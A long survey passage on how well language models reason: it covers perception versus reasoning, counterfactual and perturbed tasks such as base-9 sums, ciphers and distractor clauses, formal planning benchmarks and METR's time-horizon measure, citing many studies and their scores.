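Khoja and Hiscott also describe an experiment with ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another. An engineer enlarged the grids without changing the logic, and the models' scores dropped sharply. People would hardly notice the change, so Khoja and Hiscott suggest that the models' remaining trouble with such puzzles may come from perception.

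The experiment shows that a failure on a large grid need not mean that the rule is too hard, because scores fell while the rule stayed the same. But it does not establish that vision is the cause. Doubling a grid's width and height turns 100 cells into 400, and a model that receives the grid as text must keep track of all of them and may have to write them all out without a mistake. If it got each cell right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, it would produce a perfect 100-cell answer in 90% of attempts and a perfect 400-cell answer in 67%, with no change in its vision or its grasp of the rule.

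The drop could also be due to weak reasoning, because a solver that understands a rule as a relation between shapes should be able to apply it however many cells each shape covers. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary image size, text length and answer length one at a time.

### How much was a failure of sight?

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers to their questions by cause. They attributed 53% to perception errors, such as misjudging an object's size or the direction it faced, 41% to "latent inference" and only 5% to reasoning. But latent inference covers working out a hidden quantity, a motive or an earlier event, which many people would call reasoning. By that definition, reasoning accounts for nearly half of the errors. The researchers also excluded questions that require calculation or specialist knowledge, which left fewer opportunities for mistakes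 in logic.

Changing viewpoint is similarly hard to classify, because it requires both seeing a layout and working out how it would look from elsewhere. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 61.0% on a set of spatial tasks and people scored 87.8%. The paper attributes the difference mainly to keeping track of spatial relations and transforming them across viewpoints, and less to multi-step reasoning.

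Errors that remain after a model gets more time and better tools are stronger evidence of a problem with sight. When Guo and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 in a harness that let it inspect the images repeatedly, its score on 388 of their questions rose from 30.8% to 51.3%. But across the four combinations of model and harness they tested, the number of errors in which a model mistook an overlap in the flat picture for a real alignment in depth went only from 102 to 101. More thinking also did not help GPT-6 Astra judge whether something was within reach. It scored 22% at both medium and maximum effort.

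The systems of 2024 and 2025 were good at recognising and reading but poor at judging space and physical events, so "strong on perception, weak on reasoning" was a poor description even then. When a puzzle came as a picture, this weakness made their reasoning look worse than it was. By late 2026 the best model had closed much of the spatial gap on established tests, but not on questions about what a picture does not show. Poor perception explains some of the older failures on visual puzzles, but not the failures on mazes and maps that the models received as text.

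## Do models use a problem's structure or its likeness to training data?

A model can get a problem right by working from the relations among the problem's parts, which is structural reasoning, or by reproducing an answer or procedure from similar-looking problems in its training text. Both methods earn the same score on a familiar problem. To tell them apart, researchers keep a problem's logic but change its wording, its numbers or a convention that people usually take for granted, then measure how far accuracy falls.

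A model's accuracy can depend on how a problem is described. Rezaee cites an experiment in which Fatemi and colleagues kept the graph (a network of points joined by lines), the task and the model the same and changed only how the text described the graph. Accuracy changed by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. Researchers have used the same approach on planning problems by scrambling the names of the actions.

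### One problem, three changes

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) includes an example based on a school arithmetic problem. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis.

Changing the numbers doesn't change the method. If Oliver picks 37 on Friday and 65 on Saturday, the total is 37 + 65 + 74 = 176. Solving this version takes the same understanding as solving the original, so a model that had only memorised "190" would fail.

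Adding an irrelevant clause to a problem doesn't even change the answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues added one to a problem about counting kiwis, saying that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. Small kiwis still count, so the total is still 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

Changing the number base alters a convention but keeps the procedure of adding columns and carrying. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and each column is worth nine times the one to its right, so the carry comes at nine instead of ten. To add 44 and 58, a solver starts with 4 + 8, which is twelve, or one nine and three, then writes 3 and carries 1. Next, 4 + 5 + 1 is ten, or one nine and one, so the sum is 113. Adding 88 gives 212. A solver who ignored the instruction and worked in base 10 would get 190, which is not a valid base-9 number because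 it contains a 9.

### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built 11 tasks on this principle. Each had a default version and at least one counterfactual version that changed a convention. For example, the programming language Python numbers the items in a list from 0, and the counterfactual version told the model to number them from 1. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Google's PaLM 2.

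A model might fail such a task simply because it misread the new convention, so Wu and colleagues added comprehension checks, which were much easier questions about the convention. For addition, they gave the model a number and asked which number comes next in that base. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy (%) on two-digit sums.

| Base | Direct answer | Step by step | Step by step, after 16 worked examples | Comprehension check |
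|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 | 98.0 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 | 91.0 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 | 100.0 |

GPT-4 did worst in bases 9 and 11, even though they are the closest to 10. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing and so appear more often in text. GPT-4 also passed 90% of the comprehension checks in base 9, so it usually interpreted the instruction correctly but still could not carry it out.

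GPT-4 scored 88.4% when given sixteen worked examples. Those examples cannot list the thousands of possible two-digit sums, so it must have applied some general procedure. Wu and colleagues therefore describe reasoning and reciting as the ends of a continuum. They also found that accuracy on the default and counterfactual versions tended to rise and fall together, which would be odd if the models had only memorised the default answers.

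The size of the drop varied by task. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 correctly predicted what short programs would do in 73.5% of cases when lists started from 0, as they normally do in Python, and in 24.8% when they started from 1. On logic problems, its accuracy fell only from 98.8% to 82.7% when the researchers rewrote the premises to contradict common sense. In a task about placing objects by compass direction, its accuracy fell from 98% to 9% when the map was upside down, although it passed every comprehension check. PaLM 2 scored 84% on the ordinary map and 91% on the upside-down one.

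All these figures are for models from early 2023. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 11 tasks on models from 2025 or 2026.

### Why common tasks and common answers are easier

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, proposed an explanation that would also cover the difference between base 8 and base 9. A language model spends most of its training predicting the next word of internet text. Its accuracy should therefore depend on how common the task is in that text, how probable the correct answer is as text and, to a lesser degree, how probable the question is. They predicted this would hold even for tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer and probability should be irrelevant.

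The argument for the answer's probability uses Bayes' rule:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

The left side is the probability of an answer given the question, and the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right measures how well the answer fits the question, and the second measures how common the answer is as text. If a model had learned the rule perfectly, only one answer would fit, and the second factor would make no difference. If it has learned the rule only approximately, several answers fit to some extent. Suppose the correct decoding of a secret message fits ten times better than a wrong one, but the wrong one is a hundred times more common as English. The wrong one is then ten times more probable. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a network's errors should look as if it calculated the two factors separately, not that it actually does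 so.

They isolated the effect of task frequency with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". The same method decodes all 25 possible shifts, but three are much more common on the internet: 1, because it is the simplest illustration; 3, because Julius Caesar used it; and 13, because online forums use it to hide spoilers.

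McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 decode the same 100 news sentences under every alphabet shift, each time telling it the shift and showing it an example. It scored 82% with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about 50% with a shift of 13. On every other shift it scored below 3%, including 2% with a shift of 2. The method was the same for every shift, and if difficulty depended on the amount of counting, the score for a shift of 2 would fall between those for 1 and 3. The obvious remaining difference is how often each shift appears in text. However, 13 was by far the most common shift in the sample of web text they examined, but GPT-4 scored higher on 1 and 3. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may contain a different mix of documents.

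To test the effect of the answer's probability, they kept the shift at 13 and changed the sentences. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", but only 13% of jumbled ones, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?". Its mistakes could be fluent. With a shift of 12, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

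Rare versions of a task may also be harder, and a sorting experiment helps separate the two effects. GPT-4 put words in alphabetical order correctly 80% of the time, but in reverse alphabetical order only 32% of the time. The difficulty of working backwards does not seem to explain this gap, because GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending order (82%) and descending order (80%). Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as its reverse, but mentions the two orders for numbers at similar rates.

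Reasoning models weakened the effect but did not remove it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model. GPT-4 had formed acronyms correctly from the first letters of words 76% of the time and from the second letters 3% of the time, while o1-preview scored 100% and 99.9%. Near-perfect scores can hide a difference in difficulty, so the researchers made the sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i", and the advantage of alphabetical order returned. On ciphers, o1-preview's accuracy still depended heavily on the answer's probability, ranging from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more tokens on improbable answers.

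No one appears to have rerun these tests, but a 2026 counting experiment found similar errors. In 2023, GPT-4 correctly counted a string of 30 letters but then also answered "30" for a string of 29. The number 30 is more common in text than 29. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count identical items in a row. The median model stopped giving exact answers at about 50 items and the best at 627. Many wrong answers were round numbers. This is consistent with models favoring numbers that are common in text, but does not prove it, because a person who had lost count might also guess a round number.

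Dai and Fan also found that the way a problem is written can greatly affect a model's performance. One leading model could count up to 89 copies of the letter "a" when commas separated them, but only 19 when section signs (§) did. Across 16 models and 11 such notations, however, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in these limits (on a logarithmic scale) and the notation for only 6%.

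### Facts learned in one direction

Training text may also give a person's name before their description many times, but hardly ever after it. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time.

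The failure might have had another cause, such as the parents' obscurity, so Berglund and colleagues also trained models on invented facts. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes the design, in which some sentences put the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'") and others, about different people, put the description first. When the question reversed the order, a model was no more likely to produce the right name than a random name.

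Models can usually infer "B is A" from "A is B" when the statement is in the context window, so this is a failure to retrieve a stored fact. It also depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports accuracy of about 80% on reversed questions for GLM, which is trained to fill in gaps in text, and 0% for Llama, which is trained only to predict what comes next. A different training method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

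More text of the same kind may not help much. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the problem persists after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare in text and may never appear in both orders. The paper found that training on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names and similar phrases intact, greatly improved performance on reversed questions. No published scores appear to exist for the leading models of 2025 and 2026, so it is unclear whether they still have the problem.

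### School problems with new numbers and useless details

The kiwi problem comes from a larger experiment on GSM8K, a popular public set of more than 8,000 school-level word problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that contamination had inflated GSM8K scores. They turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 new problems. Other versions added either relevant clauses or one irrelevant clause. The team tested 25 models, giving each eight worked examples. The table shows accuracy (%) for five of them.

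| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from training instead of reasoning formally. But the evidence from changing the names and numbers in the problems is weak, because the original score comes from only 100 problems. A model that can solve 87% of such problems would typically score between 80% and 94% on a random hundred.

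Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the 25 models with a statistical method that accounts for differences in problem difficulty. They found a significant change in accuracy for only eight. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for that removed the effect in four of the eight. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under a different test, although they do not consider extensive testing important to their argument.

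The eight models also seemed to fail for different reasons. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a program to do the calculations, which suggests its trouble was arithmetic. Gemma 2B improved when the prompt made it list the given quantities before solving the problem. Długosz and colleagues found only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, whose drop they could explain solely by patterns learned in training. But they tested no model with more than 30 billion parameters and did not retest the irrelevant clauses.

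Adding an irrelevant clause to a problem lowers scores by far more than chance would explain. GPT-4o's score barely changed when the names and numbers were different, but fell by about 32 points when the problem included an irrelevant clause. Showing models eight worked examples of the same problem, with other numbers and without the irrelevant clause, generally did not restore their scores.

It is less clear what the drop shows about reasoning, because school problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, and a pupil who has learned that every number matters might subtract the small kiwis too. Some of the added clauses are also ambiguous. In one problem, the solver must work out how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini both left out the donated items and answered $39. A person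 could read the question that way too. Human scores on the same problems would help separate bad reasoning from a reasonable misreading, but Mirzadeh and colleagues give none.

Newer models are less affected by distractions. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) started from the same 100 problems and found that adding irrelevant context made the performance of GPT-4o mini collapse, but not that of o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025. The stronger models also largely withstood changes in format and wording.

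*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) found a similar result for causal reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers hardly changed across eight combinations of content and prompt, some with irrelevant context. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was less consistent when it answered directly, but became much more consistent when it reasoned step by step. Being easily distracted was therefore a weakness of particular models, not of language models in general. However, the 100 problems have been public since 2021, so contamination may have helped the newer models with everything except the distractions.

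### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Letter-string analogies led to the most direct argument about what such tests measure. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", what does "i j k l" become? The usual answer is "i j k m", because the last letter moves forward one place in the alphabet. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on these problems and on several other kinds of analogy.

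Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell responded by giving people and GPT models the same kinds of problem with the alphabet shuffled or its letters replaced by unfamiliar symbols. Suppose the new alphabet begins "q d m a t k" and the task is to replace the last letter of a string with the next one in the alphabet. Then "q d m a" should become "q d m t", but a solver who uses the ordinary alphabet will answer "q d m b". People's accuracy stayed high, while the models' fell. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' skill at analogies was less general than people's.

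Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in 2024 that the shuffled alphabet adds a second task. The solver must find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list and count from there, and language models count badly. GPT-4 solved the problems about as well as people did when it could write and run code to do the counting. The researchers therefore argued that the earlier failures came from difficulty with counting rather than with analogy.

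Lewis and Mitchell had run a check like that of Wu and colleagues and found that the models could generally name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet, so they probably did not simply misunderstand the new order. This does not fully answer the reply, because solving an analogy requires tracking several positions at once, which is harder than looking up one.

Dai and Fan's results support the idea that counting is a separate weakness. They tested 77 models with reasoning switched on and off, and the median change in the counting limit was zero, although reasoning helps with many other tasks. But they used long rows of identical items, and the median model could count about 50. A shuffled alphabet has only 26 letters, all different, so the experiment cannot show that poor counting caused the failures on analogies.

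The code experiment is better evidence. A program can look up positions, but GPT-4 still had to work out which relation the example showed and write code that applied it to the new letters. That would be hard to do by copying familiar letter sequences. Lewis and Mitchell's finding also still holds, since people managed the same problems without a computer. Whether GPT-4 "can do analogies" depends on whether handling an unfamiliar letter order is part of the skill or an obstacle to showing it.

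### When people also find the new version harder

Most people would add more slowly and make more mistakes in base 9 than in base 10. Wu and colleagues accept that people might do worse on counterfactual tasks under time pressure, but expect them to succeed given time to think and revise. They did not test this. They also point out that the two versions may differ in difficulty, because sums in base 9 tend to have more digits and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol.

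The relevant quantity is therefore the model's drop beyond the human one:

extra drop = (model, familiar − model, unfamiliar) − (people, familiar − people, unfamiliar)

If a model's score falls from 95% to 60% when problems are altered, and people's scores fall from 90% to 75%, the model's extra drop is 35 − 15 = 20 points. Only those 20 points need an explanation specific to the model. Lewis and Mitchell tested people on both the original and altered problems, which makes their result more informative than a larger drop without a human comparison. Subtracting the drops works poorly near 0% or 100%, where scores have little room to move. The result also depends on how much time the model and the people get, and GPT-4 had almost none when it answered directly in 2023.

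A model that shows a large extra drop may still have a general method. Wu and colleagues chose base-9 sums whose answers differ from the base-10 answers, so GPT-4 could not have scored 23.4% by giving the base-10 answers. The drop does prove that GPT-4's 100% score in base 10 was a poor guide to how well it could add in general. A steady score does not prove that a model uses a problem's structure, because the altered problems may also have entered its training data. This difficulty also affects the ARC puzzles.

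The pattern of errors can be more revealing than the size of the drop. GPT-4 scored 2% on a shift of 2 but more than 75% on shifts of 1 and 3. People have no reason to find a shift of 2 much harder than the other two, so human-like difficulty cannot explain the gap. The evidence about o1-preview is less clear. The model was much more accurate on probable sentences than on improbable ones, but a person decoding a message would also find it easier to spot and correct a slip when the sentence makes sense.

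## Can language models plan?

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. It is a good test of structural reasoning because planning problems have a standard notation, and researchers can replace every name in a problem without changing its logic. Language models did so badly on these problems from 2022 to 2024 that many researchers concluded the models could not plan. By early 2026, the best model had caught up with specialised planning programs on one demanding set of tasks.

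### States, actions and goals

A classical planning task consists of an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. A state is a list of the facts that are true at a given moment. Each action has preconditions (facts that must be true before it can happen) and effects (facts that it makes true or false). *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of putting down a block. The precondition is that the hand is holding the block. The effects are that the block is on the table with nothing on top of it and the hand is empty.

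In one planning problem, the goal is to stack three blocks, A, B and C, so that A is on B and B is on C. At the start, C is on A, while A and B are on the table. A hand can hold one block at a time and can lift only a block that has nothing on it. Six actions solve the problem.

| Action | Preconditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lift C off A | C is on A, nothing is on C, hand is empty | A and B on the table, C in the hand |
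| 2. Put C on the table | Hand holds C | A, B and C on the table |
| 3. Pick up B | B is on the table, nothing is on B, hand is empty | A and C on the table, B in the hand |
| 4. Stack B on C | Hand holds B, nothing is on C | A on the table, B on C |
| 5. Pick up A | A is on the table, nothing is on A, hand is empty | B on C, A in the hand |
| 6. Stack A on B | Hand holds A, nothing is on B | A on B, B on C |

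The order of the steps matters. After step 2, the hand could stack A on B straight away, which would achieve half the goal. But it would then have to take A off again before it could move B onto C.

A simple program can check any plan, however the planner found it. Starting from the initial state, the program takes each action in turn, confirms that its preconditions are in the current state, and calculates

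new state = (old state − facts made false) ∪ facts made true

where ∪ means combining two sets. The plan is valid if every action passes and the last state contains the goal. The checker doesn't need a model answer or a human judge, and it accepts any plan that works. Finding a plan can be much harder than checking one, because the number of possible arrangements grows so quickly. Three blocks can stand in 13 arrangements and ten blocks in about 59 million.

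### PlanBench and the scrambled names

Valmeekam and colleagues built PlanBench because earlier claims about planning relied on everyday tasks, where a model might simply recall a suitable plan from its training text. Its problems are of the kinds used in the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. One of GPT-4's plans used six actions where four would have been enough, but it counted as a success because it was valid.

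The most widely used part of the benchmark is Blocksworld, a set of 600 problems with three to five blocks and solutions of 2 to 16 steps. Mystery Blocksworld contains equivalent problems but replaces the usual names with misleading words. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) compared language models with OpenAI's first reasoning models, released a week earlier. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved without being shown a worked example.

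| System | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63 | 0.8 |
| o1-mini | 57 | 19 |
| o1-preview | 98 | 53 |
| Fast Downward (a classical planner) | 100 | 100 |

Changing the names nearly eliminated correct answers from every model without extended reasoning, but it makes no difference to Fast Downward, which doesn't use the names' meanings. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the renamed problems even when the prompt explained how to translate the new names back into the original ones. Valmeekam and colleagues took this as evidence that such models retrieve approximate answers rather than plan.

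Their results for o1-preview were harder to explain that way. It solved more than half of Mystery Blocksworld, and 37% of another version that used random strings for names. But on 110 ordinary Blocksworld problems that required at least 20 steps, its score fell to 24%. When the goal was impossible, it recognised this only 27% of the time, and 54% of the time it produced a full plan anyway. It also cost $42 per 100 problems, compared with $0.65 for GPT-4o. Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer.

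Scores vary widely among newer models. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of a sample of Mystery Blocksworld problems, while GPT-5.4 solved 33%. GPT-5.4 reached 100% when a harness had it translate each problem into formal notation and pass it to a classical planner. These scores are less reliable than the earlier ones because another language model, GPT-5 mini, graded the answers. On a separate trip-planning test, Gemini 3 Flash scored 98% and GPT-5.4 scored 5%, or 3% with the planner's help. Differences this large between two strong models may partly reflect the format of their answers or the grading.

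### A contest with specialised planners

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test and checked every answer with a validator program. They chose eight domains (types of problem) from the 2023 planning competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, 360 in all, to reduce the risk that the models had seen them in training. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the formal description of the task, examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes, and had one attempt without tools. For comparison, three leading classical planners had 30 minutes for each task.

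GPT-3.5 solved none of 360 planning tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from early 2026, solved 245, compared with 234 for the best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's improvement probably came from training on problems that require reasoning.

They also replaced every name with a random string. GPT-4.1 then solved no tasks, GPT-5 fell to 152 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 231. The table shows the number of tasks solved out of 45 in each domain, with the count for the renamed tasks after the slash.

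| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 21 / 12 | 34 / 31 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches for children with allergies) | 23 | 38 / 33 | 44 / 40 |
| Floortile (robots painting a pattern on a floor) | 21 | 10 / 3 | 25 / 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 35 / 28 | 36 / 35 |
| Rovers (collecting samples and images on a planet) | 31 | 14 / 10 | 16 / 15 |
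| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 / 7 | 15 / 14 |
| Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 / 38 | 45 / 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 / 21 | 30 / 34 |
| Total | 234 | 205 / 152 | 245 / 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro leads overall because of Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same pattern of actions many times. Across the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu leads 181 to 156. The scores are somewhat noisy because each model had only one attempt per task. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks when names were replaced with random strings, which are unlikely to have helped. It is therefore safer to describe Gemini 3.1 Pro as level with the best planners than as better than them.

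Gemini 3.1 Pro trails the planners most in the Rovers domain. It solved 16 tasks, compared with 31 for Scorpion Maidu and 34 for LAMA, an older planner. This is possibly because the work has to be divided among up to 29 vehicles, each with its own route, samples and messages to send, so there is less repetition to exploit.

A model can sometimes recognise a familiar problem even after its names are scrambled. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, for example by inferring Sokoban from a grid with objects to push. It could then use what it had learned about them. Scrambling reduced its total on these four domains from 104 to 97. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner, yet its total on those four fell only from 141 to 134. Recognition therefore cannot explain most of its success, unless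 the model recognised the other domains without writing it down.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that language models can only plan by matching familiar words. Language models are still not a sensible replacement for classical planners, which ran on a single processor core and usually took seconds. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. Gemini used many more tokens when the names were scrambled, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536.

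Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required towers. This always works, but it wastes moves when part of a tower is already right. Unlike some classical planners, a language model cannot guarantee a shortest plan. A validator can reject a model's invalid plans, but a model's failure to find a plan does not prove that none exists.

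### The Illusion of Thinking and its critics

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al.) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about reasoning models. The Apple team, which included some of the researchers who had worked on the kiwi problems, tested the models on four puzzles whose size could be increased without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. Another was River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

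Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models on puzzles with and without extended reasoning, along with OpenAI's o3-mini. On the smallest puzzles, the versions without extended reasoning did as well or better. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to near zero. Close to that point, the reasoning models began to use fewer tokens, although they had plenty left. Giving them the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. The researchers inferred that the models could not reliably carry out logical steps, and suggested that the models faced a fundamental limit.

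*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) replied that the experiment had measured other things. With a boat that holds three, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the experiment marked models wrong for failing to solve it. In the Tower of Hanoi, at about 10 tokens per move, writing out the solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, more than the 64,000 the models were allowed. Some models also stopped early and wrote that they were avoiding a very long answer. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, although there were few trials.

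The program is weaker evidence of planning than it may seem, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the models could have memorized the code. Lawsen also conceded that most models had failed before nine disks, well within the token limit.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They pointed out that with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 of 255, so the models were making mistakes, not just running out of room to write their answers. Most models had also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

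Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output-limit explanation directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time and giving it the current position before each request. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress. But the same model reliably solved River Crossing for 100 pairs with a boat for four. It had more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work.

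Output limits therefore explain the failures above 12 disks, and the puzzles with six or more pairs were impossible to solve. The failures at eight disks and three pairs were real errors, but they do not establish a fundamental limit. Many people would also slip somewhere in the 255 moves needed for eight disks. In the contest with the classical planners, GPT-5 wrote a valid 1,729-step plan for the lift problem without any tools. The number of moves is also a poor measure of difficulty, because a short plan can depend on a single choice that is hard to find, while a long plan can repeat an easy pattern.

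### Does planning carry over to long practical work?

A formal planning task lists every relevant fact and says exactly what each action will do. Practical work rarely does. A programmer repairing a complex system may find that each fix reveals a new problem, and has to change the plan along the way. (Games whose rules the player has to discover pose a similar difficulty, and a later section covers them.)

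The best-known measure of long practical work comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, its 2025 paper, introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. The length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each model then tries every task six times, with tools, and METR fits a curve to the results. It can be written as

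P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. If k were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on 3-hour tasks and 25% of the time on 36-hour tasks.

Estimates of the horizon have risen steeply. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. GPT-5 also did far better than GPT-3.5 on the 360 planning tasks, so skill at formal planning and at long software tasks has risen together. We would expect this if planning skill carried over to software tasks,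 but better coding and tools would also lengthen the horizon.

The newest estimates are much less precise than the older ones. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra explains that the test has few very long tasks, that many of their human times are guesses, and that the best models now solve nearly all of them. The estimates also depend on choices in the analysis. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one statistical mistake lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable. The title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the same difficulty.

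The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for an AI system. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the systems. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Tasks of similar length can also differ greatly in difficulty. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

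Critics object more to what the tasks leave out. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* notes that a program can score every task, that none involves working with others, and that few punish mistakes. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that succeeding half the time is a low standard and that much of the recent gain probably came from tools and harnesses. METR accepts many of these limits. It found that models did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did. It also likens its human times to a new employee's, because someone who already knew the project would often be faster.

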